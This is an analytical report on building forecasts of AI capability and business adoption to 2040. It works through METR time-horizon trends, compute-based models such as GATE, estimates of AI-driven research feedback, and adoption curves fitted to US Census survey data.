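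The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each of its new scenarios, but the outlooks contain very few figures. The clearest is that the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s in Augmented Growth, which is about 2.9 per cent a year. That figure isn't enough to calculate adoption or safety in 2040. Wanless's method was better for this purpose, because he gave a figure every five years up to his final date. An AI scenario for 2045 could do the same, with early figures that people can check soon and later ones that show what the assumptions imply.

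### Making a scenario checkable

Vague wording is fine for starting a discussion, but it prevents anyone from learning whether a scenario was right. In Augmented Growth, for example, economic pressures drive "significant adoption". Two people looking at the same statistics in 2030 could reasonably disagree about whether that had happened.

A numerical threshold can be ambiguous if its unit is unclear. The OECD paper's "24 days" appears to mean days of 24 hours, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Eight doublings of the starting time horizon of 137 minutes give about 585 hours, which is 24 such days, or 73 working days of eight hours. Someone who assumed working days would set the threshold at 192 hours, about a third of the intended length.

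A checkable statement needs a date, a population, a measure and a threshold. Here is how parts of Augmented Growth might look after rewriting, with illustrative thresholds:

| Original idea | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Economic pressures drive significant adoption | By the end of 2030, at least 60% of British firms with ten or more staff tell the official business survey that they use AI. |
| AI completes tasks that could take a person a month or longer | By the end of 2030, an AI system completes software tasks that take a skilled person 160 working hours, with 80% success, in tests by an independent organisation. |
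| People stay involved in most tasks | In 2030, at least half of the firms using AI say that a member of staff approves its work before a customer receives it. |
| Unemployment stays stable | Average British unemployment in 2030 is no more than one percentage point above its 2026 average. |
| Developers usually take appropriate precautions | Of the ten developers with the most British users, at least four publish outside test results for every major system they release in 2030. If a law requires this by 2029, at least nine do. |

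The original story should stay beside the table, because a result of 58 per cent would miss the adoption threshold without making the story wrong. It's also better to check each statement separately than to pass or fail the whole scenario, because different parts of a system can follow different scenarios, as they did in Wanless's case.

The statements should also distinguish one scenario from another. AI writes all or nearly all code in at least four of the five British scenarios, so seeing this would hardly help anyone tell which one was unfolding. The adoption threshold is more useful, especially with an earlier checkpoint. If 25 per cent of firms use AI at the end of 2026 and 30 per cent at the end of 2028, adoption has grown by 2.5 percentage points a year. Reaching 60 per cent by the end of 2030 would then require 15 points a year, and a planner could stop relying on Augmented Growth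 two years before its final date.

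## Setting the path of AI capability

The British and OECD scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030. A scenario for 2040 needs a figure for AI capability in every year, because firms can adopt AI only for tasks it can already do. Forecasters get these figures by extending a measured trend, by modelling the inputs to AI development (mainly computing power, algorithms and money) or by asking experts.

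### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon suits trend forecasting because it measures AI in hours of human work. METR has about 230 tasks, which take a skilled person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. It times people on them, or estimates the time if nobody has finished the task, and typically has each AI system try each task eight times. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

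Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon at 50 per cent success, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) puts *h* at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic released in February 2026.

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the time horizon would have to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives about four months for software tasks since 2024.

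| Doubling time | Working month at 50% success | Working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

The last column uses an 80 per cent chance of success because few employers would accept even odds. At 80 per cent, the formula gives a task length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6 and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, so a working month is 7.2 doublings away instead of 3.8. The dates assume that the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same speed as the 50 per cent one. If so, even at the slowest of the three speeds, AI would pass the 160-hour test suggested earlier for Augmented Growth about a year before its 2030 deadline. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence for Augmented Growth over a faster scenario.

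The trend also appears outside software. METR compared domains and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions and mathematics contests as well, doubling every two to six months. But the answers to all these tests are easy to check, so the results lend little support to forecasts about work such as managing a hospital ward.

### Errors in the starting point

The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain. When METR excluded the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of published AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true value, and that correcting for noise could lower the horizon by 25 to 40 per cent.

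Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, because failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and raise the estimate at the long end. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

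These errors in the measured horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon is half the measured one, AI needs one more doubling, which takes 89 to 196 days. Choosing the wrong doubling time can move the date by 13 months, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

This distinction also helps in judging outside criticism. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Contrived tasks are a more serious problem. If AI has improved faster on them than on ordinary work, the trend is too steep for forecasting ordinary work.

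Many readers also mistake the time horizon for how long an AI system can work alone, a misreading that METR (2026) corrects in a January note on the measure's limitations.

A working month is also far outside the range that METR can measure. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR also says there that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it. Without longer tasks, this measure can't show whether AI reached a working month in January 2027 or February 2028.

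### Ten years of doublings

Over ten years, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 41 times if it doubled every 89 days, or 19 times if it doubled every 196 days. Starting from 12 hours, 19 doublings give tasks that would take a person about 3,100 working years, and 41 give tasks of 13 billion working years. These results differ by a factor of four million, but both are longer than any task an employer has.

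Even at the slower speed, the horizon would exceed a 40-year career by late 2032. After that, further doublings don't show which jobs AI can do. Both lines, if extended to 2036, imply that AI can do any task whose only difficulty is its length. But the trend doesn't explain why the horizon has been doubling, so a planner can't use it to tell whether the doubling will last that long, or which tasks are hard for other reasons, such as needing physical work. Relying on the trend for two or three years is reasonable, but a longer forecast needs an account of what drives progress.

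### Modelling the inputs

AI has improved largely because developers use more computing power and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result by about two thirds each year, which is equivalent to tripling the computing power. Researchers combine the two effects in a measure called effective compute. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold.

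Suppose investors stopped paying for more computing power. On a logarithmic scale, computing power contributes ln 4.5 = 1.50 to yearly growth in effective compute, and algorithms contribute ln 3 = 1.10. If the time horizon rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, progress without growth in computing power would continue at 1.10 ÷ 2.60, or 42 per cent of its former speed. The time horizon would double every nine and a half months instead of every four, and would reach one working month in early 2029 instead of May 2027. The slowdown could easily be worse, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

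Whether investment in AI continues depends partly on what AI earns. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, built for the research organisation Epoch AI, in which investment buys computing power, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment.

The stock of computing power changes as follows:

yearly change = new investment × computing power per dollar − depreciation

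Depreciation is about 30 per cent of the stock a year. Research makes chips better value, with diminishing returns:

growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *R*^λ

*H* is computing power per dollar, *R* is spending on hardware research, and θ sets the overall scale. With the default values λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.077, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10 per cent, while each tenfold improvement in chips lowers it by 16 per cent. Software follows an equation of the same form, but better software improves every computer already in use, while better chips help only new purchases.

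Adjustment costs stop investors from buying everything at once. A chip factory takes roughly two years to go from construction to production, so a sudden rush of orders drives up prices. Erdil and colleagues represent this with a formula that implies the following average price, as a multiple of the normal one:

((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ*ax*)

Here *x* is the computing power bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, *a* sets the timescale, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The model uses values of χ above 2. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and χ = 3, buying 30 per cent of the existing stock in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price per unit. The price per unit rises to 2.3 times normal for a purchase equal to the existing stock, and to 7 times normal for a purchase three times as large as the stock. Spreading a large expansion over several years is therefore much cheaper, which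 makes sudden jumps in computing power less likely in the model.

Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. The share of tasks AI can do stays constant until the largest training run reaches a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. The "FLOP gap" is the distance from the threshold to full automation, in factors of ten (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If AI can already do 10 per cent of tasks and the gap is six factors of ten, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. If effective compute keeps growing 13.5-fold a year, full automation comes 5.3 years after the threshold, or 2.7 years with a gap of three. Developers can also partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power each time the system runs.

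Output depends on capital and on all the tasks together. Because the tasks complement one another, those that only people can do limit how much the others can add to output. With the default values and fixed capital, unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks doubles output if the displaced workers leave the workforce, and roughly triples it if they move to the remaining tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, output rises 10-fold or 45-fold, respectively. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, discounting the future at 5 per cent a year.

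### What GATE can and cannot supply

Erdil and colleagues offer GATE as an online tool with adjustable settings and describe their charts as illustrative, so there is no central forecast to score. The equations suggest that automating the first half of tasks generally only doubles or triples output, and that most of the gain comes near the end, when few tasks are left to limit it.

However, full automation is an assumption in GATE. In the basic version, AI can do every task once effective compute reaches a chosen level. In an optional version, investors are unsure about this, but the true path still ends in full automation. GATE therefore can't be used to test whether computing power alone would be enough to automate jobs such as plumbing.

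Erdil and colleagues list many other limitations, which push the results in different directions. The model's planner knows the future and accounts for every benefit of research, whereas real companies don't, so investment in the model probably rises too fast. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. But it omits AI's effect on scientific research and general productivity too, which could make its growth figures too low. The set of tasks is fixed in advance, although people may find new kinds of work as AI takes over old ones.

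Another drawback of GATE for an uptake scenario is that its planner uses AI wherever that is economically worthwhile. The model leaves out cautious managers, procurement rules and staff who prefer the old system. A forecaster can use GATE's automated share for the tasks that AI can do (N in the general calculation), but still needs a separate figure for the share of firms that adopt AI.

### When AI speeds up its own development

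A fixed doubling time assumes that progress neither speeds up nor slows down. If AI systems start doing AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. But the easiest discoveries usually come first, so later ones are harder. Small differences in the balance between these two effects have very large effects over a decade. The table starts with a doubling time of four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a working month | Doublings in ten years |
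|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 17 months | 14.5 |
| As long as the last | 15 months | 30 |
| 10% less than the last | 13 months | Unlimited after 40 months |

The path in the last row can't literally happen, so it has to meet some limit within 40 months. Yet the rows' dates for reaching a time horizon of one working month are only two months apart. A twofold error in the time horizon equals four months of progress at this speed, which would hide that difference. A forecaster could track the time horizon for more than a year without learning which row applies.

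Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback directly. They multiply three quantities, and progress becomes self-sustaining if the result exceeds 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which gives a value of 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability:** about 6.5, when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
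- **Effect of capability on research:** how much a gain of one point on the index raises research productivity.

The last value must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger.

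This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold that includes training after the initial stage. Using tenfold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to 18 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

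Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent, the three values multiply to 0.59. If the number of researchers and the supply of chips keep growing steadily, this feedback eventually makes algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without feedback (1 ÷ (1 − 0.59)). Progress accelerates for a while, then settles at the higher rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different model, in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. In that model, progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and improvements shared between organisations can push the whole field past the threshold even if no single developer is past it.

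The evidence that AI already helps researchers is fairly strong, but how much it helps is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which puts the figure at roughly 4 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. All of these figures could overstate the effect on research, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and writing more code doesn't necessarily produce better software. AI systems still do badly on complex debugging.

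Faster coding won't remove every bottleneck. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went on experiments and other work outside final training runs, so researchers with better ideas may still have to wait for the computing power to test them. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI reduces one's use to zero, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making an existing model run faster, so a growth spurt of this kind seems more likely to me than decades of steady acceleration.

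Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not produce AI that is much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In a scenario, AI could design excellent training methods in 2032 but still handle insurance disputes unreliably because it lacks good data on them. An uptake scenario therefore needs separate capability paths for AI research and for the tasks that ordinary firms want done.

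### Asking experts, and building the path

Experts can consider factors that no trend or equation includes, but the dates they forecast are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Hardly any of these long-range forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody knows which experts to trust. Readers also can't infer from a date such as 2047 what AI will be able to do in 2035.

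Experts are more useful for estimating particular inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help show whether computing power is a bottleneck. Experts could also estimate the FLOP gap in GATE for one occupation at a time, which is easier to debate than a date for automating all human work.

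A scenario to 2040 can combine these methods. Suppose the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months for two years, reaching 768 hours in February 2028. If computing power then stops growing, each doubling takes nine and a half months, and the horizon reaches a working year in about March 2029. With no slowdown, it would get there in July 2028. In a third path, doubling times could shorten for two years and then return to their earlier length.

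Once the horizon passes a working year, the path should measure capability by the share of tasks that AI can do in each occupation instead of by hours, because a longer horizon no longer distinguishes one job from another. The path should also include the events that would force a revision. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for anyone who expects slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

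## Setting the speed and ceiling of adoption

Forecasters usually assume that *a*, the share of firms or people who use AI, follows an S-shaped curve, because a few adopt it early, most wait until they have seen it work, and the rest adopt it slowly or never.

### Two standard curves

The simpler of the two standard formulas is the logistic curve:

a(t) = K ÷ (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, *r* is the speed, and *m* is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The term exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Adoption takes 4.4 ÷ *r* years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, or about nine years at a speed of 0.5. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, when adoption rises at a rate of *r*K ÷ 4 a year. With a speed of 0.5 and a ceiling of 80 per cent, that is 10 percentage points a year.

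The Bass model, named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, separates two reasons for adopting:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so *a* = K × F. The left side is the yearly growth of F, and 1 − F is the share still to adopt. The coefficient *p* measures outside influence, such as advertising or a subsidy, and *q* measures imitation, which gets stronger as more people adopt. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4, F grows by 2 percentage points a year at launch. Once a quarter of eventual adopters have the product, it grows by (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25) × 0.75 = 9 points a year, and at three quarters by 8 points. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with speed *q*, but imitation can't begin until someone has adopted.

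Both formulas normally keep the ceiling fixed. *Evaluating the Applications of Health Information Technologies in China*, a study of hospitals, lists a constant market potential among the Bass model's nine key assumptions. This assumption is a poor fit for AI, because a more capable system is useful to more firms. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, partly avoids this problem by letting the share of tasks that AI can technically do rise over time. It multiplies this by the share of those tasks that firms actually automate, which follows a logistic curve. In one setting, the first share ends at 60 per cent and the second at 80 per cent, so AI eventually does 48 per cent of all tasks.

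### Fitting a curve to American firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By July 2026 the share was about 22 per cent, according to the table of Census results on a consultant's page, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

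To fit a logistic curve to these figures, the forecaster first chooses a ceiling and then rewrites the formula as a straight line:

ln(a ÷ (K − a)) = r(t − m)

The slope of the line is the speed, and the line crosses zero at the midpoint. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the two readings become ln(18 ÷ 82) = −1.52 and ln(22 ÷ 78) = −1.27. A rise of 0.25 in eight months gives a speed of 0.38 a year. Adoption of 80 per cent corresponds to ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39, which the line reaches about seven years after the second reading, in the summer of 2033.

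If the ceiling is 50 per cent, the same readings become −0.58 and −0.24, and the speed is 0.50. Adoption then reaches 40 per cent, four fifths of the ceiling, in late 2029.

| Ceiling | Speed | Midpoint | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 | July 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | Late 2029 | 29% | 37% | 56% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.50 | Early 2027 | 28% | 34% | 43% | 50% |

Both curves pass exactly through both readings, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 22 per cent, because two readings can fix only the speed and the midpoint. Extra readings don't help much at this stage because the curves, though 48 points apart by 2040, are only one point apart in July 2027. Short-term variation can be larger than that. Kent Applied's figures show the national share falling from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent in one fortnight early in 2026, which can only be noise or a temporary dip.

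The reason is clearer when the logistic curve is written as yearly growth:

growth = r × a × (1 − a/K)

The ceiling appears only in the last bracket. At 5 per cent adoption, that bracket equals 0.95 if the ceiling is 100 per cent and 0.90 if it is 50 per cent, so a small error in the speed is enough to make the two ceilings indistinguishable. Forecasters can start to estimate the ceiling from the data only when growth visibly slows, usually after the midpoint.

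### The speed-up in 2026

Newer figures move both dates forward. Kent Applied gives 24.6 per cent for the fortnight ending 4 October 2026, the last reading before the Census Bureau changed the survey's wording. Averaging six consecutive surveys removes much of the noise, because together they cover the Bureau's whole sample, which it rotates through in twelve weeks. The speeds and dates below assume a ceiling of 100 per cent.

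| Middle of the twelve weeks | Average share of firms | Speed since the previous average | Implied date of 80% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 17.9% | | |
| March 2026 | 18.9% | 0.30 | 2035 |
| June 2026 | 20.8% | 0.51 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | 23.3% | 0.64 | 2030 |

Measured from the first average to the last, the speed is 0.48, which puts 80 per cent adoption around the start of 2032. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, adoption would reach 40 per cent around the start of 2029. The choice of months matters nearly as much as the choice of ceiling, since a forecast using data only up to March would have put adoption five years later than one using only the summer's data.

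A logistic curve has a constant speed, so the speed-up needs explaining. A change of sample may explain part of it, but doesn't seem to explain much. The U.S. Census Bureau selects a new sample every year, and the previous one ran until 26 July 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. All six surveys in the August average should therefore cover newly sampled firms. But the share rose only from 21.5 to 21.8 per cent at the switch, then another 2.8 points within the new sample in ten weeks.

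A rising ceiling would also look like an increase in the speed of adoption, *r*. Suppose 23 per cent of firms use AI, *r* is 0.6, and the ceiling is 40 per cent because the other 60 per cent of firms have no use for it. Adoption grows by 0.6 × 23 × (1 − 23/40) = 5.9 percentage points a year. If better systems raise the ceiling to 80 per cent, growth rises to 9.8 points a year, although *r* is still 0.6. Someone who kept the ceiling at 40 per cent would misread this as a higher *r* and expect adoption to level off soon.

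### Finding a ceiling elsewhere

Forecasters can't yet get the ceiling from adoption figures, so they have to look at who could use the technology. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October. A ceiling of 50 per cent is already too low for very large firms in information, finance and professional services. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on an extra set of Census questions, found adoption rates of 50 to 60 per cent among these firms as early as the winter of 2025-26.

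The national share of firms using AI depends mainly on small firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while firms with 50 or more employ nearly three quarters of workers. If all the larger firms adopted AI and adoption among the smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent, only 26 per cent of firms would use AI, but they would employ about 79 per cent of workers. A scenario about jobs should therefore use an adoption curve weighted by employment, or separate curves for large and small firms.

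For small firms, the ceiling on adoption depends partly on their industry. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 14 per cent of retailers used AI, compared with 40 per cent of firms in the information sector. The Bureau also asks firms why they don't use AI, and their answers could help forecasters set the ceiling. A shop owner who finds AI unreliable may adopt it when it improves, but one who has no work for it to do may never adopt it.

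A temporary pause can look like a ceiling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart based on Census data that appeared to show adoption falling among large firms. According to Willison, the share had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer. Fitting a curve to that summer alone would have put the ceiling below 15 per cent. The Census Bureau later broadened its question, so the October 2026 figure of 40 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 12 per cent. But adoption rose by about ten points in eight months on the new question, which makes it unlikely that it had already reached its ceiling.

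Firms' plans are a better guide to the next few months than to the ceiling. In the winter of 2025-26, firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months, and it reached 21.8 per cent in July. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late April they expected 23 per cent within six months. The share had already passed that by September. Forecasters could use these plans to set a scenario's first point and use the ceiling to set the distant years.

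### How the question changes the answer

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok, adoption by that measure rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons for the change. Some respondents didn't think of themselves as producers of goods or services, and others answered no but later described using AI for hiring or accounting.

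Joining the two series counts a change in the question's wording as new adoption. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the joined figures from September 2023 to October 2026 give a speed of 0.70 and put 80 per cent adoption in the spring of 2030. Fitted separately, each series gives a speed of about 0.5, so the new wording raised the measured level but had little effect on the speed. A single correction factor cannot repair the older figures, because Allen found that the new wording raised measured adoption by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing.

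The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. Nobody has established the cause. Without the firms that didn't know, the share answering yes rose instead, from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. The change is small, but it makes the October figures poor evidence of a turning point.

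Estimates differ by much more than this between surveys. Allen compares three from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives, the firms that used AI employed 78 per cent of workers. Allen thinks the estimates probably differ mainly because the surveys sample and count different things, since large firms employ so many people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the figure only to 32 per cent and leaves 46 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys unexplained. Executives may know about uses that other respondents miss, or may want to seem up to date, and the two surveys may lead people to count different things as use.

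### Trying AI, using it and relying on it

Forecasts need separate curves for trying AI, using it regularly, and doing much of a firm's work with it. A firm that once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement has tried AI, but may not use it regularly or for much of its work. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a 2026 survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which 88 per cent had used AI, 74 per cent used it at least occasionally, and 44 per cent used it frequently. PYMNTS is a trade publication, and its figures are much higher than the Census Bureau's for small firms, so the drop from one stage to the next is more informative than the levels.

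Individuals show a similar drop from any use to daily use. In the survey Allen uses, 41 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, 35 per cent had used it for work in the previous week, and 12 per cent used it for work daily. About half the population used it outside work. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that also promotes a training course, cites a Gallup figure of 52 per cent of American employees using AI at work by May 2026.

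Very few surveys measure the share of tasks people do with AI, so working time is the nearest substitute. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Time spent with AI can understate its share of the work, since one minute of instructions may replace an afternoon of programming. Even so, a scenario that treated the 69 per cent as AI's share of work would put that share far too high.

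Yu and colleagues try to measure deep use directly. They took passages about AI from the annual reports that America's largest listed companies must file with regulators, then had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. A 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects financial results from it, and a 5 means AI is deeply embedded across the business. In 2025, 10 per cent of companies scored 4 and 11 per cent scored 5. Companies can't legally mislead investors in these filings, but they can choose how much to write about AI, so the scores partly measure disclosure.

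| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer use: people using generative AI outside work | About 50% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Work use: American employees | 52% | May 2026 | Gallup, cited by 24 Chasa |
| Daily work use: American workers | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Firm use: any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% | October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Executives' working time spent with AI | Under 4% | Early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
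| Deep use: large listed companies scoring 5 | 11% | 2025 | Yu and colleagues |

Small firms may be no more advanced. A Goldman Sachs survey of businesses that had been through its training programme found that 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). Those businesses aren't typical and are probably keener on new methods than most. In the Census data, 57 per cent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed, which leaves about 8 per cent of all firms using it in four or more.

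Deep use is less common, but it isn't necessarily spreading more slowly. In Yu and colleagues' data, the combined share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 21 per cent in 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100 per cent, the speed is 0.54, slightly above the Census speed for any use. However, technology companies make up two thirds of the companies with deep integration. Extending the combined curve to 2035 assumes that insurers and supermarkets will follow the same path as software companies, which they may not.

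### The case for slow diffusion

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which AI forecasters disagree. The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, even if its capabilities improve quickly, because there is a limit to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change.

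They have some historical support. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity reached farm households over 30 years after it reached cities. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and most American homes didn't have a computer until 20 years later. Both technologies required buyers to pay for equipment, which is less of an obstacle for AI.

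Yu and colleagues explain why firms may delay adoption even when they already have the equipment. A firm can't hand over a task until AI does it accurately enough, and building its own model to reach that accuracy is usually too expensive. It may also have to change jobs, training and management, and can lose money while it does so. Firms may be right to wait. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is best if a new technology might cause a disaster, because early users reveal the danger before everyone depends on it. In that model, adoption starts slowly and accelerates as the years pass without an accident. A slow start therefore doesn't imply a low ceiling, and a serious accident could stop the acceleration.

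The past year fits the slow view fairly well. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it grew about sixfold between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026. Over the same period, the share of firms using AI rose by about two fifths, a gain of seven points from 17 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because a share that starts at 17 per cent can't rise sixfold, but seven points would still be a very small gain if capability alone determined adoption.

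### The case for fast diffusion

Appel and colleagues make the opposite case in a paper for Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in the conclusion. They argue that AI runs on computers and networks people already have, and that typing or speaking a request takes no special training. The share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 per cent in two years. The internet took around five years to reach the adoption AI reached in two.

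AI might also help speed up its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could work out how to use itself in new settings, as skilled workers did with earlier technologies. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims in three old databases that don't match. An AI system can't handle claims reliably until the databases are reconciled, which might take a team of programmers a year. If AI can do most of that work in a month, one large cause of delay nearly disappears. The managers would still have to agree on who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim, and AI doesn't speed that up much.

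Appel and colleagues' own data show the limits of the argument for fast adoption. They found that complex uses depend on giving AI the right information about the business, and that some firms may first need to do expensive work on their data and organisation. The ease of typing a request explains why so many people have tried AI, but it is weak evidence about how quickly insurers will let it settle claims. Because the argument for fast adoption is strongest for trying AI and the argument for slow adoption is strongest for relying on it, the two conflict less than they seem to.

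Forecasts of AI use by firms differ mainly in the speed and ceiling of adoption. The curves below all start from the August 2026 average of 23.3 per cent. Their speeds roughly cover the range measured during the year, and their ceilings are illustrative.

| Scenario | Speed | Ceiling | August 2030 | August 2035 | August 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.35 | 50% | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 75% | 58% | 73% | 75% |
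| Fast | 0.65 | 95% | 77% | 94% | 95% |

The speed of adoption matters most until about 2030, but by 2040 nearly all the difference between forecasts comes from the ceiling. Long-range forecasters should therefore spend more effort estimating which firms could ever use AI than interpreting the latest fortnightly adoption figure.

### A finished forecast: doctors' electronic records

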